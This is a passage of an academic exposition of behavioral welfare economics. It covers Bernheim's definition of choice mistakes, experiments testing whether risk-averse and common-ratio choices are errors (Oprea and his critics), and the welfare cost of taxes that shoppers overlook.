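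Bernheim and Rangel reply that their method works wherever the analyst draws the line, and that when two analysts reach different conclusions, it helps to show whether they disagree because they drew the line differently. That is useful, but it means accepting that drawing the line involves judgment. Bernheim adds that the analyst can ask people what they care about. He is generally wary of surveys that ask people how well off they are, but people can more easily say whether something matters to them than how much. Asking the woman about responsibility would at least alert the analyst that her choices are a poor guide to what she wants others to do for her.

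### What Bernheim revised in 2016

Bernheim and Rangel originally argued that choices are a good guide to policy "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else." Later in 2008 Bernheim listed several possible reasons to defer to people's choices. Choice might be the best available indicator of well-being, a society that respects choices might serve its members better, or people might have a right to run their own lives.

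Not all of these grounds explain why an analyst may discard a mistaken choice. Suppose a person buys a mug because she wrongly thinks it is silver. She has still chosen it, so if choices deserve respect only because they are choices, it is not obvious why this one deserves less.

In his 2016 paper *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim starts instead from people's judgments about their own well-being, which he trusts when they understand what their options lead to. A choice deserves deference because it expresses such a judgment. The woman who thinks the mug is silver has judged a silver mug, so we can learn little from her choice about how she would judge the real one.

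In the framework as it now stands, the analyst first identifies the choices that merit deference, then applies P* to them. Bernheim and Rangel had treated deleting choices as a refinement, for use when P* ranked too little. Bernheim now makes it the starting point. He says he no longer agrees with everything he wrote before, though he keeps P*.

He also doubts that people carry a complete ranking in their heads. They weigh the aspects of an experience when they have to choose, and the weights may depend on what the situation brings to mind. The woman may therefore understand exactly what the mug is and still value it at $3 in one frame and $5 in another. Neither figure would be a mistake, and P* would give a range because no more precise value exists.

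Evidence other than choices can help in the first step by showing that someone misunderstood her options, or by helping to predict what she would choose in a situation nobody has observed. It has no role in the second step, because only P* meets the three requirements. If analysts accept those requirements and agree on the outcomes and on what people would choose, they can therefore disagree about welfare only if they disagree about which choices to discard.

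## What makes a choice a mistake

An analyst needs a reason to discard a choice, and the obvious one is that it was a mistake. Economists usually call a choice a mistake if it goes against the person's true preferences. But they infer those preferences from her choices after excluding the mistakes, which they can't identify without already knowing her preferences. Bernheim and Taubinsky call this the circularity trap.

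Bernheim considers an obvious mistake. American visitors to Britain get hurt because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Anyone who pulls a visitor out of the path of a bus expects thanks, not a complaint about interfering with her choice. But it is hard to say what makes this a mistake without assuming that we know what she wants. Calling the choice stupid doesn't give us an objective standard. Pointing to her regret doesn't help much either, because we would need a reason to trust her later view of the choice over her view at the time.

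### Two conditions

Bernheim's answer is to ask what the chooser understood. He calls a choice a mistake if it meets two conditions:

1. Her picture of the options, or of what they lead to, conflicts with information she has. He calls this characterization failure.
2. Another option was available that she would choose instead in a setting where she doesn't have this misunderstanding.

The visitor meets both conditions. She looked only to the left, and she may tell us afterwards that she thought it was safe to cross. When she looks both ways and sees a bus, she waits. We can establish this without knowing how much she values her life.

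Bernheim's other example has two closed boxes, a red one containing apples and a yellow one containing pears. Norma has looked inside both, but she now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas better than apples, so she picks the yellow box. If she would pick the red one after looking again, her choice was a mistake. If she also likes pears better than apples, she would still pick the yellow one, so her choice was not a mistake, even though she made it for the wrong reason.

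The definition covers only misunderstandings that conflict with what the chooser could have known. If someone had secretly swapped the fruit after Norma looked, the definition would not count her choice as a mistake, because she was just unlucky.

An analyst can often check the first condition by asking factual questions. Before Norma chooses, he can ask her what she thinks is in the boxes. If he waits until afterwards, an answer like "I wish I had picked the red box" may mean only that she has changed her mind, whereas "I forgot there were pears in this one" shows that she misunderstood. He needs to know only that she was wrong about the pears and would otherwise have picked the red box, not that she expected bananas.

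Bernheim's method can be used even when nobody knows the true odds. Kőszegi and Rabin could identify Fiona's error because a fair coin lands tails half the time, but we don't know the odds of most risks so precisely. Suppose Norma will pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. We don't know her real chance of passing, or whether she would enjoy the money more after passing or after failing. But we can ask how many of her past science tests she passed, and check her answer. Suppose she says 70% when her records show 90%. If she will pay $80 once we remind her, and we can't find anything else she has got wrong, Bernheim would use the $80 figure. If she had turned down the ticket at $70 before the reminder, her poor memory would have cost her $10.

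Sometimes people misunderstand their options in every setting they normally encounter. Suppose Norman knows nothing about finance and saves nothing. Advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would get him to save 10% of his income, but they wouldn't teach him anything, so neither choice deserves much trust. Bernheim imagines a third setting, where a neutral adviser explains the consequences of each savings rate. If Norman then chooses 8%, and prefers 10% to nothing when those are the only options, the advertisements make him better off. We can conclude this without judging how much he ought to save.

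The definition avoids circularity because it compares two choices by the same person and distinguishes between them by facts about her understanding. It still requires evidence about both settings, because an adviser who corrects one misunderstanding may introduce another, or may persuade while appearing to explain.

### Boxes and fruit

Bernheim's definition relies on a distinction between two kinds of judgment. A direct judgment is about something a person cares about for its own sake, and an indirect judgment is about a means to it. If Norma cares about fruit, her ranking of apples and pears is direct and her ranking of the boxes is indirect. Her ranking of the boxes was faulty because it didn't match her ranking of the fruit.

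If someone choosing between fruits ultimately wants the pleasure of eating, even her choice of fruit is an indirect judgment, and she can get it wrong if she has never tasted a pear. Bernheim trusts her choice between open boxes of fruit as long as she knows what eating each fruit is like.

Bernheim argues that behavioral economics has discredited many indirect judgments but no direct ones. When an economist says that people like something too much, the economist has usually found that they misunderstand what it leads to. Otherwise, the economist just disagrees with them about what makes a good life. A critic could reply that every choice we observe involves indirect judgment, and that human reasoning is too poor for us to trust any of these choices. Bernheim answers that the research has found problems only in limited areas.

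### Three ways to choose badly

We can write Norma's problem as choosing x from a set X to make u(g(x)) as large as possible. Here X is the set of boxes, g gives the fruit in each box, and u is her ranking of fruit. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, use a version of this formula that allows for uncertain outcomes, and distinguish three failures:

- **Characterization failure.** She is wrong about X or g. She may not notice the red box, or may think the yellow one contains bananas.
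- **Judgment failure.** She ranks the fruit by some other standard, v, when her own objectives are given by u.
- **Optimization failure.** She knows what is in the boxes and what she wants, but doesn't pick the best one.

Optimization failure is hard to detect. Someone who dislikes risk may find it tiring to work out how much she dislikes a small gamble, and so take the bet with the higher average payoff. She could still answer every factual question about the bet correctly. Bernheim and colleagues examine two broader tests that might detect such cases, based on how confident people are in their choices and whether they make similar errors in tasks with known answers.

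The 2026 paper argues that no evidence could prove a judgment failure. For example, an analyst might claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to their health. He might show that they care about health but don't think about it when they buy a drink, that they have false beliefs about the risks, or that they don't understand what those risks mean for how long and how well they will live. Any of these findings could establish that they drink too much, but each would show a characterization failure rather than a judgment failure. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, the analyst has no further facts to give them.

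I find this persuasive when the analyst cares more about health than the drinker does. The case is less clear when the drinker disagrees with herself. Suppose she knows all the facts, resolves every morning to drink water, and buys a soda every afternoon. Many people would call this weakness of will. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that this description assumes her morning ranking is her real objective, when she may embrace a different one in the afternoon. The evidence shows that she has two rankings, but not which one should count. So we can't prove a judgment failure here either, though it doesn't follow that her afternoon choice is good for her.

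The claim also depends on what it means to understand a consequence. A 20-year-old may know the odds of getting diabetes but have little idea of what living with it is like. By Bernheim's standard for fruit, this looks like a characterization failure. But if failing to imagine an illness vividly enough counts as a misunderstanding, an analyst could attribute almost any low weight on health to misunderstanding. The analyst would have to decide how vividly a person must imagine the illness, and couldn't determine that from medical facts.

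Some writers would also disregard choices made out of sadism. That may be right, but it overrules the person's objectives on moral grounds without showing that she has made a mistake by her own standards.

### Choices that could be better without being mistakes

A shopper who always buys the same canned tomatoes may be paying 30 cents more than she needs to. If comparing the cans would take ten minutes, the saving probably isn't worth her time, so her habit isn't a mistake. But a consumer group could compare the cans once on behalf of a million shoppers and choose better for all of them.

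Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and a perfect ability to optimize would choose differently. Every mistake is improvable, but a sensible shortcut can be improvable without being a mistake. They prefer the broader term because it is hard to tell whether a shortcut saves enough effort to justify a worse choice.

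Analysts use tests for improvable choices to exclude those choices from the welfare-relevant domain. Flagging good choices does more harm than missing bad ones, because a government may use the result to overrule people who knew what they were doing. A test that misses many bad choices can still be useful, since other tests may catch them.

### Dominated options

An option is dominated if another one is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Suppose two health plans cover the same care, but one costs $600 more a year and has a $500 lower deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts. Someone who chooses the more expensive plan loses at least $100 a year, whatever her medical bills. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite a 2017 study by Bhargava and colleagues, who found that most employees at a large American firm chose dominated health plans.

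We can call such a choice a mistake by assuming only that people prefer more money to less, without finding out what they misunderstood. But when one plan dominates all the others, choosing a plan is a math problem with a single right answer, whereas most decisions also depend on what a person wants. People may reason differently about those decisions. They may not see that the same math applies, or they may fall back on rules of thumb.

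Counting dominated choices can also mislead when several good options remain. Suppose a woman who dreads large bills has the plan that wastes $100. After a seminar, she switches to a cheap plan that covers little hospital care but isn't dominated by any other. Her switch reduces the number of dominated choices but may leave her worse off.

### Choice reversals

If someone chooses differently when only the frame changes, she may have made a mistake in one of the frames. The reversal doesn't show which one, or even that there was a mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky mention studies in which the weather on the day people decided affected their choices, even though those choices had no immediate consequences. Nobody has good grounds for saying that rain impairs people's judgment and sunshine doesn't, or the other way round. People may just weigh the same considerations differently from one day to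 the next.

Asking the person to pick a frame may not settle the matter, because the same error can affect the answer. Suppose that when some items come in shiny wrappers, Norman ignores the rest. If he does this only when he sees the wrappers, he may sensibly ask for plain ones. But if merely thinking of shiny wrappers distracts him, he will ask for the display that misleads him.

Consistent choices don't prove good judgment either, since a shopper can misread a label the same way every week. Identifying mistakes therefore depends largely on Bernheim's first condition, because evidence of a misunderstanding can show which of two conflicting choices to discard.

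### Violations that people take back

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to let people identify their own mistakes. They asked 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, about six axioms of rational choice. One was condition α, which here requires someone who chooses a lottery from a set of three to choose it again when only one of the others is available. The researchers presented the axioms as rules, with colored circles standing for lotteries. A subject could let a rule make a choice that might determine her pay, or make that choice herself.

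To check whether subjects would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom. Under one of these opposite rules, a subject who chooses black from black, gray and white gets gray when only black and gray are available. Subjects accepted the real axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

The subjects then made 33 choices among lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Wanting to follow an axiom did not help subjects follow it. They violated an axiom 30% of the time if they had accepted it and 24% of the time if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

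Finally, each subject saw her conflicting choices next to the rule she had accepted. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything alone. In 47% of cases subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they dropped the rule and kept their choices. They left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes that the subjects recognized. But people may revise a choice because they like to appear consistent, whatever the rule. The opposite rules help to test this. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the data and confirmed that, across all six axioms together, people revised their choices to fit a real axiom more often than to fit an opposite rule. When they analyzed each axiom separately, the difference was clear for only two: the axiom about choosing from three lotteries,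 and transitivity, which requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C.

The independence axiom requires that if you prefer one lottery to another, you still prefer it after mixing each with the same third lottery. In a separate online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people revised 31% of the relevant choices to fit this axiom and 31% to fit its opposite. If revising a choice shows that it was a mistake, then violations of the opposite rule were mistakes just as often as violations of the axiom. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 people on the axiom about choosing from three lotteries. It supported the original finding, with smaller effects.

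Choices that people refuse to revise are also hard to interpret. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the usual reasoning that people who persist in violating an axiom regard the violation as rational. Bayle and colleagues suggest instead that some axioms are too complicated for people to see the violation even when someone points it out.

I think revision is weaker evidence of a mistake than it first appears, even for the two axioms where it works best. A subject who revises may have understood every lottery and learned only that her choices were inconsistent. Bernheim and Taubinsky worry that pointing out such conflicts can push people to settle a question they were undecided about.

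### What pharmacists buy

Another approach is to see what well-informed people choose. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, combined household purchase records with surveys about shoppers' occupations and knowledge. A store's own headache remedy contains the same active ingredient as the national brand and usually costs less. The average shopper bought the national brand 26% of the time, and pharmacists 9%. Chefs likewise bought national brands of staples such as salt and sugar less often than similar non-chefs.

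If pharmacists want the same things from a headache pill as everyone else, the gap suggests that many shoppers would switch if they knew what pharmacists know. But the comparison doesn't show any one shopper changing her mind. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that experts may have different tastes and misunderstandings of their own. Medical training might make people worry too much about their health, for example. A nervous shopper may also get more relief from a brand she trusts. Telling her that the pills are identical might save her money but make the pill work less well.

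### Two descriptions of the same investment

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi avoid the need for experts by comparing a person's choices with each other. In Bernheim's example of the method, Norman can buy either a $10 investment that earns 6% a day, compounded daily for 15 days, or an asset that pays $24 in 15 days. Their payoffs are within a few cents of each other, so any difference in what he will pay comes from how the assets are described.

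Suppose Norman will pay $20 for a promise of $24 but only $16 for an investment that will grow to $24. He may be forgetting that interest earns interest, in which case he expects the investment to grow to only about $19. The gap alone doesn't prove this, since the two descriptions might draw his attention to different things, so the researchers also test whether people understand compound interest. If Norman fails the test, they discard his valuation of the investment and keep his valuation of the promised $24.

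The gap then measures the harm. If the price of the investment is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $24, Norman makes a mistake only when it falls between $16 and $20. This happens one time in six, and he misses a gain of $2 on average, so his expected loss is about 33 cents. If the gap were $8, he would make mistakes twice as often and lose twice as much on average each time. Doubling the gap therefore quadruples the expected loss, as with the deadweight loss of a tax.

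The researchers used this method to evaluate financial education. In the 2015 version of their study, the main course greatly improved people's understanding of compound interest, and people said they used what they had learned. They also valued the complicated investments more highly, which should have helped if most people underestimate compounding, but overall they were no better off. The course changed their behavior by encouraging them to invest, not by explaining interest, so it also raised the valuations of people whose valuations didn't need correcting.

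Suppose the course adds $4 to everyone's valuation of the investment. Norman now values it correctly. Norma, who already valued it correctly at $20, now values it at $24, and her expected loss equals his before the course. *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, the version published in 2022, compared two courses that looked equally good by the usual measures (test scores and the direction in which behavior changed) and found that only one reduced the average size of people's errors.

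The method detects only errors that the simpler description removes. If Norman badly misjudges how much he will need the money in 15 days, he may misprice both assets by the same amount, and the gap between his valuations will be zero.

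## Three tests for mistakes compared on risky choices

The two broader tests for improvable choices might catch failures that factual questions miss. One is based on confidence, and the other on errors in similar tasks with known answers. Researchers have tried all three tests on choices between gambles, where people behave in two ways that standard theory can't easily explain.

### Two puzzles about gambles

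Suppose Norma can take $23 for certain or an 80% chance of $30. The gamble pays $24 on average, but she takes the $23. Economists call this small-stakes risk aversion. In standard theory, people avoid risk because a dollar is worth more to them when they are poor than when they are rich. This explains why Norma insures her house, but not why she gives up a dollar on average to avoid the gamble, since winning $30 won't make her noticeably richer.

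Now suppose we cut both probabilities to a fifth of what they were. Norma can have a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30, and this time she goes for the $30. This switch toward the riskier option is the common ratio effect. It conflicts with expected utility theory, in which a person weights the utility of each prize by its probability. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, her first choice implies that

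u(23) > 0.8 × u(30).

Multiplying both sides by 0.2 gives

0.2 × u(23) > 0.16 × u(30),

so she should have preferred the 20% chance of $23.

Norma may like certainty, in which case neither choice is a mistake. Or she may find gambles hard to evaluate and use a rule of thumb instead. The difference matters to insurance regulators. Suppose she pays $12 to insure her headphones against losses that average $10. If she dislikes small risks, the peace of mind may be worth the extra $2. If she is following a faulty rule of thumb, she would be better off without the insurance.

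### Gambles with the risk taken out

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for similar patterns in tasks without any risk. He showed subjects sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. In half the tasks, he would open one box at random and pay the subject its contents, so the set was a lottery. In the other half, he would pay the total in all the boxes divided by 100, so the same set paid $22.50 for certain. He calls this version the lottery's deterministic mirror.

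Subjects valued each set by choosing between it and each of a series of increasing certain amounts. Anyone who values this mirror at anything other than $22.50 is making a mistake that can cost her money, whatever her attitude to risk.

The 184 subjects in the main experiment treated the lotteries much as people had in earlier studies. Compared with the average payout, they undervalued likely gains and overvalued unlikely ones, and did the reverse for losses. They also weighted a possible loss 1.5 to 2 times as heavily as an equal gain. Findings like these are the main evidence for prospect theory, the most influential alternative to expected utility theory.

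The same subjects made the same errors with the mirrors. Their over- and undervaluing was about 97% as strong as with the lotteries, and their aversion to losses was about 80% as strong. Subjects who showed the patterns more strongly with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors (correlation 0.62). The results persisted when Oprea made the arithmetic easier. Changing how he asked for valuations shifted the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

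Oprea concludes that these patterns arise largely because a set of boxes is hard to value, and that they reveal little about how people feel about risk. He therefore argues that economists should not accommodate them in welfare analysis. In an earlier draft, which Bernheim and colleagues quote, he wrote that theories of risk preference designed to explain such patterns are "unlikely to contain much normative content." He counts even a sensible shortcut as a mistake if it leads to the wrong valuation, so what he calls a mistake is close to what Bernheim and colleagues call an improvable choice.

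### Did the subjects know there was no risk?

Oprea's argument works only if his subjects knew that the mirrors were riskless. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed his data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and found that 75% of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. These subjects also preferred dominated lotteries, such as a 25% chance of $25 over a 75% chance of $25, five to ten times as often as people in previous studies. Among subjects who answered every question correctly, the median valuation of the mirrors was right or nearly right, but valuations of the lotteries still showed the usual patterns.

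Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, objects that the median hides how the rest of the group behaves. Even the subjects with no errors misvalue mirrors on average, and about 75% of their deviations are in the direction prospect theory predicts. Their errors in valuing lotteries and mirrors also remain correlated. He adds that he wrote the questions to train people, and that they made fewer errors as they went. An early error therefore doesn't show that someone was still confused when the real tasks began.

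Both sides can be right about the numbers. The median shows that a typical careful subject valued the mirrors about correctly, and the mean shows that those who didn't mostly erred in the familiar direction. But some of the subjects who erred may have thought they were valuing lotteries. They would then have applied their attitude to risk in both versions, which would produce both the familiar errors and the correlation. To find out, a researcher needs to know what each subject believed about each task.

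### Three tests, three conclusions

Bernheim and colleagues collected this information in an experiment with 999 people recruited online. Including the follow-ups, they studied more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions.

Subjects chose between two bags of colored tickets. In the risky tasks, the researchers would draw a ticket at random to determine the prize. An unmixed task offered a choice between a certain amount, such as $23, and a chance of $30. A mixed task divided both probabilities by five, as in Norma's second choice. In half of the unmixed tasks the certain amount was $1 more than the gamble's average payout, and in the other half it was $1 less. Someone who cared only about the average payout would therefore take the certain amount half the time.

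Each risky task had a risk-free counterpart, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount. Instead of an 80% chance of $30, one bag paid 0.8 × $30 for certain, and subjects had to work out that this was $24. The other bag paid $23. The right choice was the bag that paid more. The researchers still call the $23 bag the "safe" option, although neither bag carries any risk.

The first test checks whether subjects understood the options. Before each choice, subjects filled in a table with the chance of drawing each color and the prize it carried. They took the safe option in 74% of unmixed risky tasks and were 15 percentage points less likely to take it in mixed tasks, so they showed both of Norma's patterns. They got 11% of the tables wrong. If misunderstanding caused the patterns, the patterns should be weaker when subjects filled in the tables correctly.

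For the other two tests, the researchers used a separate group, who filled in their tables only after making all their choices. These subjects rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The second test treats a rating below 50 as a sign that the choice is improvable, and 11% of risky choices were rated below 50. The third test, pattern matching, compares the risky tasks with the risk-free ones. Subjects made errors in 24% of the risk-free tasks by choosing the lower-paying bag. If these errors follow the same pattern as the risky choices, the analyst infers that the risky choices contain errors too.

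The last column of the results table shows how much more often people took the safe option in unmixed tasks than in mixed ones.

| Choices | Safe option, unmixed tasks | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| Risky, table incorrect | 67% | 8 points |
| Risky, confidence 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| Risky, confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Risky, whole second group | 76% | 17 points |
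| Risk-free, whole second group | 64% | 14 points |

Neither pattern is a mistake under the understanding test, since both were stronger when people filled in the tables correctly. Under the confidence test, it is a mistake not to show these patterns, because people who took the gamble were more likely to doubt their choice. Both patterns are mistakes under the test based on risk-free tasks.

### What the understanding check misses

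The researchers can also use the risk-free tasks to test how well the understanding check works, because they know which choices are wrong. Subjects who filled in their tables before choosing picked the better bag 97% of the time when the table was correct and 65% of the time when it wasn't. But about a quarter of the wrong choices came with a correct table, so the check missed them.

Someone who wrote down that one bag pays $24 and the other $23, and then chose the $23, may have doubted her arithmetic. When subjects made this kind of error in unmixed tasks, 68% of the time they chose the bag that required no calculation.

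The check probably misses more mistakes in risky tasks, where people must do more than compare two numbers. Some subjects faced the same gamble against both certain amounts. In 6% of these cases, they took the gamble when the certain amount was higher and refused it when the certain amount was lower. They may have been nearly indifferent, but the reversal casts doubt on at least one of the choices. The check missed three-quarters of these reversals.

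Asking more questions wouldn't necessarily help. If the researchers asked people for the average payout of each gamble, they would flag those who cared about the average and got it wrong, but also those who got it wrong and didn't need it to decide.

### Why people doubt their choices

The confidence test assumes that someone who reports low confidence thinks she may have chosen badly. Bernheim and colleagues checked this with 600 new subjects, who made ten choices each and then rated possible reasons for their doubts. Four of the reasons suggest that the choice could be improved:

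- She wasn't sure she had understood the options.
- She may have applied her own standards wrongly.
- She hadn't thought hard enough about what she wanted.
- She had used a mental shortcut that might have misled her.

The other four reasons do not. She might see more than one reasonable way to compare the options, be unsure how she would feel about the outcome, have picked an option that could turn out badly, or be almost indifferent. The researchers explained the reasons with examples about a man choosing between two social events, and 83% of subjects passed a quiz on them.

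For risky choices, a reason for low confidence that suggested room for improvement was rated top in 22% of cases, and one that did not was rated top in 87% (the figures overlap because of ties). The most common top-rated reason, in half of cases, was that the chosen option was risky. Someone who takes an 80% chance of $30 may report low confidence simply because she could end up with nothing. This would explain why low confidence was associated with choosing the gamble.

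In risk-free tasks, the top reason suggested room for improvement in 52% of cases, so a low rating can mean different things in different kinds of task. The researchers also tried a more precise question, asking 349 people how certain they were that their choice was best given their preferences and information. The corresponding figures for risky choices were 38% and 81%, so better wording helped only a little.

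People may misreport the reasons for their doubts too. The researchers estimate that 26% of subjects who took the certain amount were less than fully confident and mainly blamed the riskiness of what they had chosen, even though it carried no risk. Bernheim and colleagues reply that anyone who distrusts such reports can't rule out the innocent explanations for low confidence, and so shouldn't use low confidence to discard choices. The evidence is also limited because they asked about any rating below 100, while the test discards only choices rated below 50, and the least confident people may have had different reasons.

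### When a certain payment looks like a gamble

Pattern matching requires risk-free tasks that resemble risky ones, and the resemblance can mislead people. A subject who prefers $23 to an 80% chance of $30 may mistake a certain payment of 0.8 × $30 for the same gamble and choose the $23 for the same reason as before. Her choice is wrong, because 0.8 × $30 is $24. But she made it because she misread the risk-free task, so we can't infer from it whether she was right to avoid the real gamble.

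Subjects who filled in the tables before choosing described 12% of the risk-free tasks as involving risk. When they made this error, they took the "safe" option 71% of the time in unmixed tasks, with a common ratio effect of 23 points. When they recognized that there was no risk, they took it 53% of the time, and the effect was 4 points. Hardly anyone made the opposite error of describing a risky task as risk-free.

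Bernheim and colleagues then tried to prevent the confusion. In one follow-up, they used a red box to remind subjects that the task involved no risk. In another, with 1,200 people, they described the risk-free tasks much as Oprea had, as the total of all the tickets in a bag divided by 100. Half of these subjects also received a reminder. The figures for this follow-up come from the tasks each subject did first.

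| Condition | Safe, risky tasks | "Safe", risk-free tasks | Wrong choices, risk-free tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 24% |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 55% | 11% |
| Reminder | 77% | 56% | 20% |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| Oprea's format, with reminder | 76% | 53% | 27% |

*The first two columns of figures cover unmixed tasks only.*

In every version, people avoided real gambles about equally often. With reminders, they still made many errors in the risk-free tasks, but the errors no longer leaned much toward the "safe" option. This is hard to explain if the difficulty of the task itself pushes people toward the safe option. Wu, one of Oprea's critics, found similar results with a similar reminder.

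The experiments also test Oprea's replies to his critics. He had suggested that errors on comprehension questions identify inattentive people, who take the same shortcuts in every task. If so, people who made no such errors should show weaker patterns in risky tasks too. In the follow-up that used his format, people who made no errors took the safe option slightly more often than those who did, 81% of the time compared with 75%. Bernheim and colleagues note, however, that Oprea found a small difference in the other direction in his own data.

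Oprea had also argued that feedback on wrong answers cleared up the confusion. In the main experiment, subjects who got a practice question about risk-free tasks wrong received feedback too, yet they later saw risk in 27% of those tasks, compared with 5% for other subjects. That experiment used different questions from Oprea's, so it doesn't show directly that his training failed.

Confusion may not explain all of the similarity. People might also misread, simplify or miscalculate both kinds of task in the same way, and their risky choices could then be improved. But 82% of subjects in the first reminder experiment said they did calculations in the risk-free tasks, against 48% in the risky ones. Those who calculated in the risk-free tasks took the "safe" option in 55% of those tasks, but in 78% of the risky ones. An error that showed up in their arithmetic does not seem to explain why they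 avoided gambles.

Some people also seem to avoid options that require arithmetic. In another experiment, 300 subjects had to calculate the risk-free payments before choosing. They chose the option their own answer favored 94% of the time when that option needed no calculation, but only 74% of the time when it was the one they had calculated. If they were unsure of their sums, they did face a kind of risk, and may have disliked it as they dislike other risks. This too would produce the same pattern in both kinds of task, but it would not show that avoiding real gambles is a mistake.

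### Why discarding a good choice is worse than keeping a bad one

If one test misses a mistake, the analyst may still find it with another, but further tests will not restore a good choice that the analyst has already discarded.

Wrongly discarding a choice also affects the welfare ranking differently from wrongly keeping one. Suppose Norma takes the $23 when she reads one description of the options and the gamble when she reads another. If the analyst keeps both choices, the unambiguous choice relation doesn't rank the two options. If he discards her choice of the gamble because she was nervous about it, only her choice of the $23 is left, and he will conclude that she is better off with the $23. A regulator could then cite her nervousness to take away a gamble she wanted. Keeping a mistaken choice usually leaves the ranking open when choices conflict, but it can be just as misleading if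 every remaining choice reflects the same mistake.

The understanding check also produces false alarms. In the main experiment, 17% of the correct risk-free choices came with an incorrect table. Bernheim and colleagues aren't worried about these, because someone who misreads the bags and still picks the better one has been lucky, and a planner can't reliably infer what she wants from her choice.

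### Does Norma really dislike small risks?

The follow-ups weaken the evidence that people avoid small gambles by mistake, but they don't establish that people prefer to avoid them. The conclusion that people prefer to avoid them depends on the understanding check, and we can't tell how many mistakes that check misses in risky tasks, where no single choice is objectively right. Norma could fill in every table correctly and still follow a crude rule, such as always taking the certain amount.

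One result also casts some doubt on the idea that she has a stable preference. In the follow-up that used Oprea's format, each subject did a block of risky tasks and a block of risk-free ones. Subjects who did the risk-free block first chose the safe option in only 66% of unmixed risky tasks, and their common ratio effect was less than one point. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that tiredness or carry-over from the first block may explain this.

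If subjects were tired, an analyst would have a reason to discard the later choices. But working out ten averages may have led people to see the gambles differently, and it isn't obvious which way of seeing them is better. If Norma would take the $23 before the arithmetic and the gamble after it, and the analyst accepts both choices, they don't show which option is better for her.

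## Welfare formulas when buyers misperceive a tax

Deciding which choices to discard is easier when the error concerns a price. Customers in the sandwich shop who look only at the menu board think they are paying $4 when they are paying $6. An analyst who trusts what customers buy when the board shows the full price can calculate the harm done by the hidden tax from how far sales fall when the posted price rises and how far they fall when the tax rises. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, derived this calculation and tested whether American shoppers overlook sales taxes.

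### The triangle with a hidden tax

The attention weight, θ, is the fall in demand caused by a small hidden tax divided by the fall caused by an equal rise in the posted price:

θ = (∂x/∂t) / (∂x/∂p),

where x is the quantity sold, t the tax and p the posted price. In the sandwich shop, each dollar added to the board price drives away ten customers. If a $2 tax added at the till drives away ten customers instead of 20, θ is 0.5.

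To find the deadweight loss, let s be the number of sales lost for each dollar added to the posted price. Customers act as if the price had risen by θt, so the shop loses θts sales. The customers who leave are those who valued a sandwich least. One of them valued it at barely more than it costs to make, another at θt more than that, and the rest fall evenly in between. The average surplus lost per sale is therefore θt/2, and the total is

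½ × θt × θts = ½θ²t²s.

When θ is 0.5, the $2 tax prevents ten sales with an average surplus of 50 cents, a loss of $5. A visible tax would have caused a loss of $20. Halving attention cuts the loss to a quarter because half as many sales disappear and their average surplus is half as large.

An analyst who applied the ordinary formula would multiply the ten lost sales by half the tax and get $10. He would be wrongly assuming that the highest value any of the lost customers placed on a sandwich was $6, when it was $5. He can use the response to the tax to count the lost sales, but he needs the response to the posted price to work out what they were worth. *The Simple Economics of Salience and Taxation* derives the same results from supply and demand diagrams.

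If customers ignore the tax completely, the shop still sells 60 sandwiches. Customers are worse off than under a visible tax, losing $120 of surplus instead of $100, because 20 of them pay $6 for a sandwich they value at less. There is no deadweight loss only because the treasury collects the whole $120.

Hiding a tax can also shift its burden from sellers to buyers. When production costs rise with output, sellers usually respond to a tax by cutting their price to win back customers, but they have less reason to do this if few customers have noticed the tax. Chetty and colleagues compare two markets where the same tax reduces demand equally. In one, buyers notice the tax but don't respond much to prices, and sellers bear 75% of it. In the other, buyers respond strongly to prices but mostly overlook the tax, and sellers bear 27%. Unlike in standard theory, the burden also depends on whether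 the law collects the tax from buyers or sellers, because sellers are more likely to include a tax in the posted price if they have to pay it themselves.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that a tax affects people's welfare only through what they end up consuming. Under this assumption, the visibility of the tax is a frame, and the effort of working out the full price doesn't count toward welfare. The formula also assumes that people's choices reveal their normative preferences when they can see the full price.

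The welfare claim depends on the second assumption, which allows the analyst to use the demand curve to value the lost sales. If customers overestimate how much they will enjoy a sandwich, the formula still includes that error, even though it corrects for their mistake about the tax. The formula also applies only to taxes meant to raise revenue, since a tax meant to correct an error may do good by changing what people buy.

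Chetty and colleagues present their method as an application of Bernheim and Rangel's. They exclude choices made under a hidden tax from the welfare-relevant domain and keep those made under visible prices. An analyst who kept both kinds of choices would get a range of values for the sandwiches, and therefore a range for the loss.

The formula is the same whatever the reason people underreact to a tax. Some shoppers may forget the tax, and others may round it down or misremember the rate. The formula also works if people overestimate the tax, in which case θ is greater than 1.

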